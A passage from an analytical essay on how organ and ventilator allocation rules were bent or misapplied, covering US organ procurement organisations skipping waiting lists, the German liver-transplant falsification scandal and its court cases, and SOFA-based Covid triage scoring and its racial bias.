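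The OPTN added to the difficulty in 2021, when it replaced the old local zones for kidneys with circles that have a radius of 250 nautical miles. The change increased the number of offers and the number of hospitals each OPO had to deal with.

An open offer gave the OPO a quick acceptance and let the centre choose a patient who was likely to do well. The Times found that at least 16 hospitals kept "hot lists" of patients to call. There can be a decent reason for such a list. UVA Health in Virginia, for example, said that its list contained people who had agreed to accept lower-quality kidneys.

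Open offers also saved OPOs money. Hospitals pay an OPO a set fee for each organ, so faster allocation lowers its staffing costs without reducing its income. South Carolina's OPO phased out its allocation team and gave the work to staff who were already managing donors. Three former employees said that executives gave them a spreadsheet of preferred doctors to call when staff were too busy. The OPO's chief executive said that staff used the spreadsheet only for organs at risk of going to waste.

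The allegations about Lifebanc in north-east Ohio were more serious. It allocated more than a third of its organs out of sequence, and more of those went to the Cleveland Clinic than to all other hospitals combined. Ten current or former employees said that Lifebanc was steering organs to the clinic. Some of Lifebanc's senior leaders had once worked there, and Lifebanc paid the clinic for medical advisers. Lifebanc said it chose centres that were likely to accept the organs, but University Hospitals, also nearby, accepted organs at a higher rate than the clinic. Lifebanc replied that it made open offers to University Hospitals too, and the clinic said it did not control allocation.

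### Who lost and who gained

The Times analysed more than 500,000 transplants since 2004. It found more than 1,200 people who had died in the previous five years after an OPO skipped them near the top of a list, meaning above the place where doctors usually accepted that type of organ. For kidneys in 2024, that was the top 12. Skipping may not have caused all of these deaths, because doctors might have turned down some of the organs anyway. The count is also incomplete, since hospitals do not always report deaths to the registry.

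The patients who benefited were often healthier. In recent years, 80 per cent of donated hearts went to patients sick enough to be in hospital, but when OPOs skipped the list, under 40 per cent did. White patients made up 39 per cent of the waiting list but received 46 per cent of all transplants in 2024, and 50 per cent of those in which an OPO had skipped someone.

Yu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for kidneys. They studied 4,313 donors whose kidneys went to two different patients, one in sequence and one out of sequence, so differences between donors could not explain differences between recipients. Black patients received 40 per cent of the in-sequence kidneys and 32 per cent of the out-of-sequence kidneys. The corresponding shares were 51 and 55 per cent for white patients, and 7 and 11 per cent for Asian patients. Recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys were also more likely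 to have private insurance and a college degree. Those already on dialysis had spent a median of 2.7 years on it, compared with 4.7 years for in-sequence recipients.

That last difference matters because, since 2014, the kidney rule has credited patients for their years on dialysis. An open offer lets a hospital ignore those years, so OPO staff were partly undoing the reform, probably unintentionally.

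Findings on race differ. In another study by Jesse Schold, one of Yu's co-authors, recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys tended to be non-white, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. They were also more likely to have private insurance and to have avoided dialysis before the transplant, so the two studies' findings on access to care are consistent. A few centres received a third of all out-of-sequence kidneys between 2020 and 2023.

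### Whether skipping saved organs

The Association of Organ Procurement Organizations calls these offers "rescue pathways" and blames the government for conflicting rules. Its president, Dorrie Dils, told the Times that the organizations skipped the waiting list only for lower-quality organs that doctors had repeatedly rejected.

In *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate the chance that a donor's kidneys would go unused, based on the donor's medical history and the refusals so far. The average estimate was 22 per cent for donors whose kidneys were placed in order, 40 per cent for donors with a kidney placed out of sequence and 72 per cent for donors whose kidneys nobody used. The model overestimated non-use in the sample as a whole, so these figures are better as a ranking than as probabilities.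 They still suggest that the kidneys for which staff skipped patients were, on average, harder to place.

However, many out-of-sequence kidneys do not fit Dils's description. Only a third of those in 2022 and 2023 had already been refused 100 or more times. In 2024, 37 per cent had above-average quality scores. In the pairs that Yu and colleagues studied, the OPO had already placed one kidney through the normal list, typically with the ninth patient.

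If the second kidney was really at risk, the obvious hospital to call was the one that had just accepted the first, but OPOs sent only one in seven there. The out-of-sequence kidneys travelled further and spent nearly five more hours in cold storage. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital may not want to take the same risk twice, and the national data do not record damage to one kidney of a pair. Anatomy may also be a smaller factor, since 58 per cent of the out-of-sequence kidneys were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and are often harder to transplant. But it would take a lot of damaged or hard-to-transplant kidneys to explain a 17-fold rise in these cases over four years. Patient and kidney survival were similar in both groups.

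National discard figures are weaker evidence than both sides suggest about whether skipping the list prevents waste. *Health Equity*, a summary by the law firm HLB of a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, reports that the proportion of kidneys discarded rose by 6.8 per cent between 2020 and 2023, while out-of-sequence transplants increased almost ninefold. Critics conclude that skipping does not prevent waste. But OPOs were recovering kidneys from older and sicker donors in the same years, so discards might have risen even more without skipping.

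The period when OPOs began to skip fewer patients is more informative. He and colleagues compared the years before and after the end of October 2024. The out-of-sequence share of kidney transplants fell from 20.2 to 16.8 per cent, while the share of recovered kidneys that surgeons transplanted rose from about 70 to 72 per cent. If open offers had been rescuing large numbers of kidneys, more kidneys should have been discarded when OPOs made fewer of those offers.

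The comparison has weaknesses. OPOs recovered 4 per cent fewer kidneys in the second year, and may have passed over some of the worst kidneys. The OPTN also changed its quality index at the start of that year. Still, OPOs skipped patients less often for good and middling kidneys, while the rate for the lowest-quality group stayed at about 30 per cent. They seem to have cut back mostly where the argument that skipping prevents waste was weakest. I think open offers probably save some poor kidneys, but that can't justify most of the skipping OPOs were doing by 2024.

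### What the government changed

Federal regulators had known since 2022 that OPOs were skipping more patients, according to the Times. HRSA formally raised the matter with the OPTN in August 2024. On 21 February 2025, after seeing a summary of the newspaper's findings, HRSA ordered the OPTN to produce a plan within six weeks.

HRSA also rejected the OPOs' legal defence. A federal regulation allows an exception to prevent waste, but HRSA said the exception applies only when a transplant centre already has an organ that its intended patient cannot use. On this reading, OPOs never had the authority to skip patients, however urgent the case, and the OPTN's committee had spent years closing cases for a reason that had no legal basis.

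The OPTN's policies did not define an "offer". HRSA told it to define the term, set out acceptable ways of making an offer, and ban offers to hospitals rather than to individual patients. HRSA also asked for a record of how many organs each patient had missed because of skipping, with public totals for OPOs and transplant centres. DPC (2025), a patient-led dialysis group, wanted HRSA to investigate whether skipping reduced discards at all and to publish the findings.

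By May there were too many cases for the committee to examine individually, so HRSA (2025) told it to look for patterns at each OPO and hospital and send notices to those with the most cases. This was a sensible way to change behaviour, but it gave each patient even less attention. The government launched a public dashboard on 27 August, as Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reported. Medicare also began to monitor skipping in a trial of new payments for kidney transplant hospitals, according to HRSA (2025).

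The rate across all organs fell from about 20 per cent in 2024 to 9 per cent by early 2026, according to Anagnostides and colleagues, who cite a later Times report. OPOs made this cut in little over a year, mainly in response to letters, notices and publicity. They could hardly have done so that quickly if a lack of time had forced most of their earlier decisions to skip the list.

Punishment has been much rarer. In September 2025 the government decertified a Miami OPO, but Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) lists the reasons as unsafe practices, errors and underperformance. A Florida judge has since let a new federal rule for removing weak OPOs go ahead, according to Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'*. If the rule rates OPOs mainly by how many organs they place, it will renew the pressure that encouraged skipping.

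There is still a case for a fast route for organs that really are at risk. HRSA has let the OPTN resume work on one, provided that it publishes each protocol before anyone uses it. Proposals have used the quality index to select roughly the worst quarter of kidneys for a fast route, but Guan and colleagues note that an earlier experiment of this kind did not increase the number used. They propose a model that takes hospitals' refusals into account to predict which kidneys will go to waste. Anagnostides and colleagues suggest fixed triggers, such as a number of hours without blood flow, and open offers to every centre within a certain distance. OPO staff could abuse a time limit by starting late, but reviewers could at least check the recorded times.

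A written threshold would also help patients, because a doctor who knew the rule could object before the organ was gone. Marcus's surgeon had phoned both LifeGift and the Illinois hospital to say he wanted the kidney, and had offered to collect it himself. LifeGift gave it away when it had been outside the donor's body for only ten hours, and by the time he found out, surgeons were already transplanting it. Marcus's doctors filed a complaint but got no reply. Under HRSA's instructions of May 2025, a complaint like theirs should now lead to a closer review of the OPO. Marcus received a less compatible kidney that summer, and he still needed dialysis two days a week when the Times published its investigation.

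## Falsified patient data in German liver transplantation

Some German hospitals reported false medical data to move their own patients up the match run, and the agency that ranked the patients then followed the order exactly. American organ agencies, by contrast, skipped patients by departing from the match run.

That agency is Eurotransplant, a private foundation in the Netherlands that allocates organs in eight European countries. For German patients, it applies rules from the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer). Since 2006, Germany has ranked most adults who need a liver by MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), a score that estimates the risk of dying within three months. Unlike the British TBS, MELD does not factor in how long a patient would live after the transplant.

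### Thirteen points for a false dialysis report

The original formula uses three blood results:

*MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43*

Bilirubin rises as the liver fails and creatinine rises as the kidneys fail. Both are measured in milligrams per decilitre. The INR measures how slowly the blood clots. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each doubling of a result worth the same number of points. Results below 1 count as 1, and creatinine above 4.0 counts as 4.0. The Federal Court of Justice, in its judgment on the Göttingen case (BGH, 2017), put the risk of death within three months at 1 per cent for a score of 6 and 98 per cent for the maximum score of 40.

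Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a patient whose kidneys have failed can have a low creatinine result just after treatment. *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver* explains that the rules correct for this by setting creatinine to 4.0 for anyone who has had at least two dialyses in the previous week. The correction is sensible, but it allows a hospital's report of dialysis to replace a laboratory measurement. The table shows the effect of a false dialysis report for a hypothetical patient with healthy kidneys.

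| | True report | False report of dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin 3.0 | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| INR 1.8 | 6.58 | 6.58 |
| Creatinine 1.0, or 4.0 with dialysis | 0 | 13.27 |
| Constant | 6.43 | 6.43 |
| **MELD** | **17** | **30** |

The falsification adds the most points for patients whose kidneys work. Someone with a true creatinine of 3.0 would gain less than three points from it.

A difference of thirteen points in the MELD score could decide whether a patient got a liver. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* reports that the mean score for ordinary liver allocation in Germany was 34 in September 2010, so a patient with a score of 17 had little hope of an ordinary offer. In *Regelverstöße in der Transplantationsmedizin*, Otto (2013) gave an example in which a false dialysis report raised a patient's score from 23 to 34.

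Eurotransplant's software calculated and ranked these scores correctly. Eurotransplant's staff never saw the patients and had to follow the ranking even if they knew that someone lower down needed the liver more. A surgeon could also accept the offer without breaking any rule about offers. The only wrongdoing occurred when the hospital entered false data.

### What the auditors found

The affair became public in July 2012 with reports about the university hospital in Göttingen. The Irish Times' *Doctor allegedly manipulated organ transplant lists* reported that the invented records of kidney problems in liver patients were inconsistent. For example, many patients with supposed kidney trouble had normal levels of urea, a waste product that builds up when kidneys fail, according to New Matilda's *German Organ Racket Busted*.

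Two commissions then audited all 24 German liver programmes for the years 2010 and 2011. The medical association ran them jointly with the hospital federation and the public health insurers. The government described their methods to parliament in Deutscher Bundestag's *Überprüfung der Transplantationszentren in Deutschland durch die Prüfungskommission* (2014). Eurotransplant supplied each hospital's past reports and flagged dialysis in patients with normal creatinine and new blood results that had moved a score by more than five points. Teams of two commission members and two independent liver specialists visited the hospitals and looked for records or bills showing that the dialysis had taken place. If it had, they checked whether the patient had needed it. Where they found repeated violations, they examined more patients and sometimes more years.

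The false reports that earned the most points were therefore among the easiest to find, and Eurotransplant had the data all along. But until 2012, outside auditors visited a hospital only if they already suspected something, *Aufarbeitung der Regelverstöße* (Verrel, 2013) reports.

Otto's figures for the finished audit include the extra years.

| Centre | Patients checked | Patients with violations |
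|---|---|---|
| Göttingen | 105 | 79 |
| Leipzig | 265 | 76 |
| Munich (Technical University) | 135 | 38 |
| Münster | 67 | 26 |
| The other 20 centres | 610 | 77 |

Not all of these rule violations were lies. The auditors suspected systematic or deliberate falsification only at the four named centres. False dialysis reports were the typical method, but Otto also lists urine added to blood samples, blood from a different patient, and an anticoagulant given to raise the INR. Some doctors misstated the number and size of liver tumours, because patients with certain early cancers could receive an exception that raised their score. Others listed patients with alcoholic liver disease who had not been abstinent for the required six months.

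The audit also had weaknesses. All 18 auditors were volunteers, and eight of them sat on the medical association's standing committee on transplantation. Visits took about six hours on average. In Berlin the auditors checked only a tenth of the transplants and found nothing wrong. Experts hired by the Göttingen hospital concluded that the commission had done its job inadequately, and the government declined to discuss their report.

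Münster disputed 16 of the 25 violations that the commissions' published report counted there, according to BRF. The dispute was partly over whether a blood-cleaning treatment designed mainly for failing livers counted as dialysis. The rule specified only that creatinine was 4.0 for "dialysis patients". The auditors decided that the treatment counted only if the patient's kidneys were also impaired. They then failed to recognise a similar treatment in Munich and wrongly cleared it. The auditors' reading fits the rule's purpose, but a hospital could have read the wording differently in good faith.

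### Loyalty, money and silence

Doctors had reasons other than greed to falsify patient data. A transplant doctor knows their own patient and has a duty to fight for that person, while the patients who would lose their places on the waiting list are strangers, mostly in other hospitals. In the German system, the same doctors had to supply the figures used to rank their own patients against those strangers.

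Otto reports that some doctors excused the falsification by arguing that the allocation principle was wrong because it made them operate on people who were already too ill. The argument had some merit. In Eurotransplant's area, only 57 per cent of patients with a score of 35 or more survived the first year after a transplant, compared with 81 per cent in the United States. But a false report left the principle in place and only exempted one hospital's patients from it.

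Hospitals also had reasons to want more transplants. Otto names bonus payments, careers, prestige, hospital funding and the large number of competing centres. Verrel, a criminal lawyer, points to the habit of judging programmes by their case numbers. Loyalty to patients and financial motives are hard to tell apart, since the same operation helps the patient and adds to the hospital's case numbers. The auditors found no sign that hospitals had favoured private patients.

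A false report usually depended on other people keeping quiet. At Göttingen, coordination office staff typed the data into Eurotransplant's system (Landgericht Göttingen, 2015), and someone could have compared the entries with the dialysis records at any time. *The Silence of Organizations* (Zeier, 2021) treats the affair as an example of how organisations keep quiet about wrongdoing.

### The Göttingen trial

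Prosecutors charged a surgeon who had worked at Göttingen since October 2008 with attempted homicide in eleven cases and with causing three patients' deaths through transplants that, in the prosecutors' view, the patients had not needed. The attempted-homicide charge concerned other patients ranked lower in the match run. In March 2013 a higher court in Braunschweig accepted that false reports to Eurotransplant could amount to an attempt to kill those patients, according to Böse's *Zum versuchten Totschlag durch Manipulation der Zuteilung von Spenderorganen*.

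The surgeon spent eleven months in custody. On 6 May 2015 the regional court in Göttingen acquitted him of all charges and ordered the state to compensate him for his detention. Prosecutors appealed over eight of the attempted-homicide counts. On 28 June 2017 the Federal Court of Justice rejected the appeal, which made the acquittal final.

The courts found that he had arranged for false dialysis reports in six of those eight cases. All six patients were in danger of dying soon, and he acted to help them. The judges found no evidence that he took improper payments, and they did not find that he acted mainly to perform more operations or raise his reputation. In the other two cases, he put women with alcoholic cirrhosis on the waiting list too early. Their files also contained false data, but the regional court could not establish that he had caused or approved it.

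### Proving harm to someone nobody can name

AFP's *Organ transplant scandal prompts calls for German reforms* (2013) quoted Jens Spahn, then a health spokesman for the governing Christian Democrats, as saying that manipulation "could mean a death sentence for other patients". The courts had to decide whether that was true for any particular patient, and whether the surgeon had intended it.

Under German law, a person can intend a death without wanting it, if they recognise it as a real possibility and accept it. But the Federal Court of Justice reasoned that a bypassed patient would die of liver disease, and that the surgeon's contribution would be the patient not receiving a liver. For harm of this kind, the legal test is whether the missing help would almost certainly have prolonged the person's life. To be guilty of an attempt, the surgeon would have had to believe that a liver would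 almost certainly prolong the patient's life.

The judges held that the surgeon could not have believed this. Between 5 and 10 per cent of patients die during a liver transplant or immediately afterwards. The bypassed patient might also have been too ill for surgery that day, the liver might not have suited them, or their hospital might have had no free operating theatre. The surgeon did not know who the patient was, so he could not rule any of this out.

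Since every transplant carries that risk, this test makes a homicide conviction for manipulating a waiting list almost impossible. Other lawyers had proposed tests that were easier to meet. The BGH cites Verrel among those who think an attempt does not require a belief in near-certain rescue. Ruth Rissing-van Saan, a former presiding judge of the same court, thought that when someone interrupts a rescue, judges should not consider how it might have turned out.

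The regional court had acquitted the surgeon on a different ground, that he had trusted the bypassed patients would soon get another liver. The federal judges considered this defensible too. Experts confirmed that patients with very high scores received many offers. In five of the six cases, the first patient he had displaced later had a successful transplant. The sixth died without one, after ranking first for nine offers. Yet the surgeon knew that some 400 to 500 people on the liver list were dying without an offer in time. An unknown number of them would have died even with the fastest possible transplant.

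Rosenau (2013) traced the outcomes of nine patients on one match run from the case. By 2013, five had died after later transplants, two had become too ill for surgery, one had recovered without a transplant, and one was alive after receiving a liver. Several of the five had received their livers within about two weeks of the disputed transplant. Nobody can say whether an earlier or different liver would have saved them.

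The harm may also have fallen on someone much further down the list. Hans Lilie, who chaired the medical association's transplant commission, suggested in The Irish Times that the first fourteen patients might have been unaffected and the fifteenth harmed.

Criminal courts struggle to connect a false report to a particular death. Suppose a hundred false reports each raise a different stranger's risk of death by five percentage points. About five people will die who would otherwise have lived. But in each case the false report probably made no difference, so a court that takes the cases one at a time will find no victim. The people who made the reports are still responsible for lying and for the risk they imposed.

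The judges also wondered whether criminal law should protect such an unreliable ranking from false reports. INR results for the same patient varied between laboratories, which changed the MELD score by three to five points on average and by as much as twelve. Women and bedridden patients tended to score too low because they had less muscle and so less creatinine. This argument is the weakest part of the judges' reasoning, because random laboratory errors, unlike false reports, do not favour patients whom a doctor has chosen. The bias against women is more serious, but false reports for other patients make that disadvantage worse.

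### Six months without alcohol

The two women with alcoholic cirrhosis would have died within days without a transplant. The medical association's rules excluded them because they had not been abstinent for six months. Prosecutors argued that listing them anyway was an attempt to kill whoever would otherwise have received the livers.

The Federal Court of Justice rejected this because Germany's constitution requires parliament itself to define what is criminal. The judges accepted that the association's rules were a kind of government regulation, although the association is a private body. But the Transplantation Act had given the association only vague instructions, so breaking its rules could not turn a doctor's act into homicide.

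The judges also found the abstinence rule unlawful. Parliament had authorised the association to set out the state of medical knowledge, and no medical evidence supported a strict six-month exclusion. Experts told the regional court that even if half of these patients drank again, only about 4 per cent would lose the new liver. About 73 per cent of patients were alive after five years. Abstinence can improve how a damaged liver works, but the cirrhosis remains. For someone who could not survive six months, the rule amounted to refusing treatment, and they saw a conflict with the constitutional rights to life and equality.

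The federal prosecutor replied that everyone on the list belonged to a community of fate and had to obey its rules until a court struck them down. This objection is serious because if one hospital ignores a bad rule, its patients gain an advantage over equally ill drinkers at hospitals that obey it. The judges answered that nobody had settled how a patient could challenge the rules in court, and that these two women had no time to try. They would not use homicide law to defend an unconstitutional rule.

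### Who may write the rules

Their decision did not settle the larger dispute over liver allocation. Under the Transplantation Act, livers should go to patients according to urgency and the prospect of success. These criteria often conflict, and medical research cannot determine how much of one to give up for the other. Otto therefore calls allocation a problem for society as a whole and asks who has the authority to regulate it.

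Doctors can revise a rule faster than parliament can, and they know which blood tests are reliable. But the abstinence rule shows how a moral judgement can pass as a medical one when only a professional body writes the rules. Members of parliament also complained, with reason, that nobody had told them about the emerging problems while they were amending the transplant law (Deutscher Bundestag, 2012).

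Since 2013 the association has had to give reasons for changes to its allocation rules and get the health ministry's approval. This makes a minister answerable for the rules, although parliament still has not set the balance between urgency and success. In 2014, when asked about the disputed dialysis treatments, the government told parliament that judging the state of medical science was not its job. If the ministry takes the same view of the allocation rules, it may approve the next abstinence rule too. Parliament could avoid this by setting the balance itself and leaving the measurements to doctors, and it did later legislate directly on intensive-care triage.

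### A new offence and regular audits

In June 2013 the Bundestag made it a specific offence for a doctor to deliberately record or report a patient's condition falsely in order to favour that patient on the waiting list. The offence carries up to two years in prison and was introduced in a bill mainly about unpaid health insurance contributions. Prosecutors must prove the lie and its purpose, but not that anyone else was harmed. The offence could not apply to the Göttingen surgeon, whose reports dated from 2010 and 2011. The older law provided only for fines and covered allocation errors by Eurotransplant, but not false reports from hospitals.

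Each transplant centre must now make listing decisions in a conference of several specialties, with at least one member from a department not directly involved in transplantation. Eurotransplant receives the members' names, and the members are responsible for every report that affects allocation. This partly meets the tracing condition, because named people now have to understand the data and answer for it. A doctor who wants to lie also has to deceive or persuade colleagues who have less to gain.

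According to Deutsches Ärzteblatt (2015), auditors have been able to visit any centre without warning since August 2012, although they generally gave a day's notice in the liver audit. They may read all files, question staff and sit in on the conferences. A confidential office for whistleblowers, led by Rissing-van Saan, had received about a hundred submissions by November 2013.

These changes did not end the problem at once. Auditors reported in Bundesärztekammer (2017) that systematic violations had stopped at Göttingen from 2013 and at the German Heart Centre in Berlin, which had reported itself to prosecutors, from 2014. Deutsche Krankenhausgesellschaft (2018) then announced systematic irregularities in Cologne's heart programme and Frankfurt's liver programme. The first audit of Frankfurt had found only three violations among 28 patients. The commissions reported consistently positive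 results for transplants between 2016 and 2018, and they still publish their findings every year.

### Fewer donors

Organ donation fell nationwide by 12.8 per cent in 2012, according to the Sächsische Landesärztekammer's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2012*. There were 1,200 donors in 2011, so the fall amounts to about 150 donors. If the scandal caused even part of this fall, it may have led to more deaths than the false reports themselves did. A false report sends a liver to the wrong patient, who may still live because of it, but when a donor is lost, no patient receives the organs.

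Many people in German transplantation blamed the scandal for the fall in donor numbers, but the evidence is mixed. Donor numbers had already dropped by 96 in 2011, before the public learned of the manipulation in mid-2012. The German Transplantation Society argued in a statement on idw that lost trust was not the reason, because about 80 per cent of people in surveys still supported donating in principle. However, general approval is a weak guide to what a family decides in a hospital. In the anthropological study *A revealing scandal*, Rehsmann (2023) asks whether the public had trusted the system in the first place.

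Whatever the cause, the decline in donors lasted. Ritschl reports in *Organ shortage, patient survival and waiting list mortality* that Germany had about 14 donors per million inhabitants until 2011 and 10.4 in 2015. The median MELD score at which patients received a liver had risen from 17 to 28 since the country adopted MELD.

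## Ventilator scoring in American hospitals during Covid-19

American plans for rationing ventilators were meant to save as many lives as possible, so they put patients with failing organs at the back of the queue. In German liver allocation, by contrast, failing kidneys move a patient up the waiting list because the sickest patients come first.

Crisis standards of care are state and hospital plans for when there is no longer enough equipment or staff for everyone. They replace the usual practice of treating whoever arrives first. According to *Performance of Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines in a Cohort* (Jezmir, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021), more than 30 states developed them during the Covid-19 pandemic. Nearly 90 per cent of the states with a triage formula based it on the SOFA score.

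### From six organs to a priority tier

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds the grades, so the worst possible total is 24. Doctors grade the lungs by the oxygen in the blood, the circulation by blood pressure, the liver by bilirubin, the kidneys by creatinine, clotting by platelet count, and the brain by a test of consciousness. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) points out that SOFA's designers meant it for monitoring patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and not for predicting who would survive.

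Most states grouped the totals into tiers. In a shortage, a hospital would treat everyone in the first tier, then the second, until the ventilators ran out. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes three widely imitated versions, from Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland. The table applies them to two invented patients with equally severe pneumonia, one of whom has had kidney disease for years.

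| | Healthy kidneys | Chronic kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 3 | 3 |
| Circulation | 1 | 1 |
| Consciousness | 1 | 1 |
| Liver and clotting | 0 | 0 |
| Kidneys | 0 | 3 |
| **SOFA score** | **5** | **8** |
| Pennsylvania (first tier: 0 to 5) | First tier | Second tier |
| New York (first tier: 0 to 7) | First tier | Second tier |
| Maryland (first tier: 0 to 8) | First tier | First tier |

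The second patient's creatinine was high long before the pneumonia, but SOFA scores it like sudden kidney failure. In a severe shortage, this patient would not have received the ventilator in Pennsylvania or New York because of that score. In Maryland, the two patients would have tied on SOFA alone.

Some states counted poor kidney function twice, once in the SOFA score and again as a chronic illness. Massachusetts published rules on 7 April 2020 that converted the SOFA score to between one and four points, then added two points for a major chronic illness and four for a severe one. *Applying crisis standards of care to critically ill patients* (Molina, Cash and colleagues, 2021) reports that the major illnesses included kidney disease with a creatinine above 3. Under those rules, the first patient in the table would have had one point and the highest priority, while the second, whose creatinine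 was above 3, would have had four points and intermediate priority.

Health equity experts and community leaders objected that Black and Hispanic patients were more likely to have the listed illnesses. On 20 April, thirteen days after introducing the list, the state replaced it with a doctor's estimate of life expectancy. The second patient's total would then have dropped to two points, enough for the highest priority, unless the doctor expected the patient to die within five years.

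### The people around the score

Crisis standards usually gave the scoring to someone other than the patient's own doctor. *Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care* (2020), the University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group's plan for the university's hospitals, was one of the more detailed. It called for triage officers, experienced critical-care physicians working in shifts, to score patients and assign the ventilators. They could not treat any of those patients at the same time. The treating doctor could then keep advocating for one patient without also having to rank that patient against others, a conflict that had tempted German liver doctors to lie.

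Triage officers would keep rescoring patients, and could take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another who was more likely to survive. A review committee had to check every such transfer first, and every decision about a patient who could not speak for themselves and had no one to speak for them. Ventilators that patients had brought from home were exempt.

A patient could appeal only on the ground that the team had misapplied the policy, for instance by adding up the score wrong. The treating doctor or another clinician had to bring the appeal, and the committee aimed to answer within 30 minutes. The patient with kidney disease could therefore have had a wrong creatinine result corrected, but could not have argued that creatinine was a poor guide to surviving pneumonia.

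This limit is reasonable because nobody can redesign a formula in half an hour with a patient waiting. But it means people need a chance to object before the shortage begins. The university's working group wrote its plan in a few months in the spring of 2020 and said it would revise the plan after hearing from the public. Only one of the group's 18 members was listed as a community member, and that person was a professor of philosophy.

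A few hospitals also hid patients' identities from the people ranking them, so that race, disability or wealth could not sway the decision. *No protocol and no liability*, an article about New York's pandemic planning, cites a survey by the Association of Bioethics Program Directors in which only 7.7 per cent of hospital policies required this. Half of the hospitals surveyed had not yet written a policy. Hiding identities can restrain a prejudiced triage officer, but it cannot correct a scoring formula that is inaccurate for a whole group.

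The last part of the design was legal protection. On 2 April 2020 New York gave health workers, administrators and hospital managers immunity from civil and criminal liability for harm resulting from the crisis. The law excluded gross negligence and reckless or intentional misconduct, but specified that decisions resulting from a shortage of staff or equipment did not count as such. At about the same time, Governor Andrew Cuomo said "there's no protocol" when asked about triage, although the state had published ventilator guidelines in 2015.

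Legal immunity is easiest to defend when a triage officer follows a published rule, because a grieving family can still hold the people who wrote the rule to account. New York protected its decision-makers from lawsuits while its governor denied that there was a rule. A family there could not have sued the doctor, and no official admitted having set the priorities.

### How well SOFA predicted survival

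Researchers often test a score by its area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a worse score than a randomly chosen patient who lived, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

Jezmir and colleagues tested two states' rules on 2,272 Covid patients on ventilators at 68 American hospitals. New York's tiers had an AUC of 0.61, and Colorado's rule, which added points for chronic illness, had an AUC of 0.67. The researchers then simulated a hospital with one ventilator and five patients, some of whom had survived and some had died. New York's tiers produced a tie 94 per cent of the time, so a lottery would have chosen the patient. Including the lotteries, New York's rule selected a survivor in 61 per cent of groups and Colorado's in 70 per cent.

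The ties arise because the first tier is so large. *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care through Simulation* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) used records of 3,707 ventilator admissions in Rochester, New York, 86 per cent of which fell into New York's first tier. The researchers assumed that anyone without a ventilator would die and that hospitals never moved a ventilator from one patient to another. With 500 ventilators for every 1,000 patients, about 363 people survived under a pure lottery, 376 under New York's tiers, and 392 under a rule that put younger patients first.

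Ethicists had long debated whether hospitals should save the most lives or the most years of life. In this simulation, the rules that saved more lives also saved more years. Compared with a lottery, the age rule gained 3,408 years of life per thousand patients and New York's tiers gained 416.

Hermsen and colleagues found even weaker results for New York's tiers. They studied 7,660 critically ill patients at 22 Midwestern hospitals, built their models on the Chicago-area hospitals and tested them on those around St Louis. In that test, the tiers had an AUC of 0.51 and the ungrouped SOFA score had an AUC of only 0.54. SOFA predicted death rates of 13 per cent for patients under 40 and 14 per cent for those over 80, but the actual rates were 5 and 31 per cent.

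Their remedy is to add age to the score:

*priority score = SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)*

A lower total means a better chance of survival, and every ten years of age adds as much as 2.6 SOFA points. A 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 8 gets 11.1 and an 80-year-old with a SOFA score of 4 gets 20.1, so this formula would put the 30-year-old first. New York's tiers would put the 80-year-old first. The formula raised the AUC in St Louis to 0.62, which is still poor. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, a study of 2,648 hospital patients with Covid, reports an AUC of 0.795 for age alone, but it included patients outside intensive care, who are probably easier to tell apart from the dying.

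New York's guidelines were meant to save the most lives, but their ranking of patients hardly reflected who was likely to survive, so they come close to failing the tracking condition. Some ethicists consider a lottery the fairest method. A state that agreed could have adopted one openly, and patients would then have known that ventilators would be allocated by chance.

### Racial bias in the score

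Miller and colleagues used records of 95,549 patients treated in intensive care at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black and white patients had nearly identical SOFA scores, with a median of 4 in both groups. But at the same score, Black patients were less likely to die. In Pennsylvania's first tier, 2.7 per cent of Black patients died, compared with 3.8 per cent of white patients.

Of the six SOFA grades, only the kidney grade overstated Black patients' risk, while the clotting grade understated it. The kidney grade uses raw creatinine, without the race adjustment that delayed Black patients' placement on the kidney waiting list. Chronic kidney disease is also more common among Black Americans, and it can raise a patient's score, as in the example of the two pneumonia patients.

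To estimate how many people this could harm, Miller and colleagues raised the tier limits for Black patients by two points, the amount needed to give both races the same odds of death among those eligible for treatment. By that standard, Pennsylvania's tiers would have wrongly excluded Black patients in 2,601 of 16,688 hospital stays (15.6 per cent) in a severe shortage. In a mild shortage, the number fell to 379, but that was more than half of the stays in which a Black patient would have gone without treatment.

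These counts are probably too high, because they are based on average death rates across whole groups. Black patients in the study were on average almost eight years younger than white patients. A group with many low-risk members can have a low average death rate even if the score is accurate for patients near the limit. Raising the limit until the averages match could admit some Black patients at greater risk than the white patients narrowly excluded. When the researchers adjusted for age, chronic illness and diagnosis, the racial difference shrank but did not disappear.

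A separate study led by Deepshikha Ashana, who also worked on Miller's, found similar results. According to Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, SOFA would have wrongly kept 9 per cent of all Black patients out of the first tier.

Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, seemed to find the opposite, with no significant link between race and priority score among 1,127 patients at two hospitals. Miller and colleagues answer that this test checks only how many patients of each race are placed in each tier, not whether the patients in a tier are equally likely to survive. Their own data would almost have passed it too, since the racial make-up of the tiers was nearly the same.

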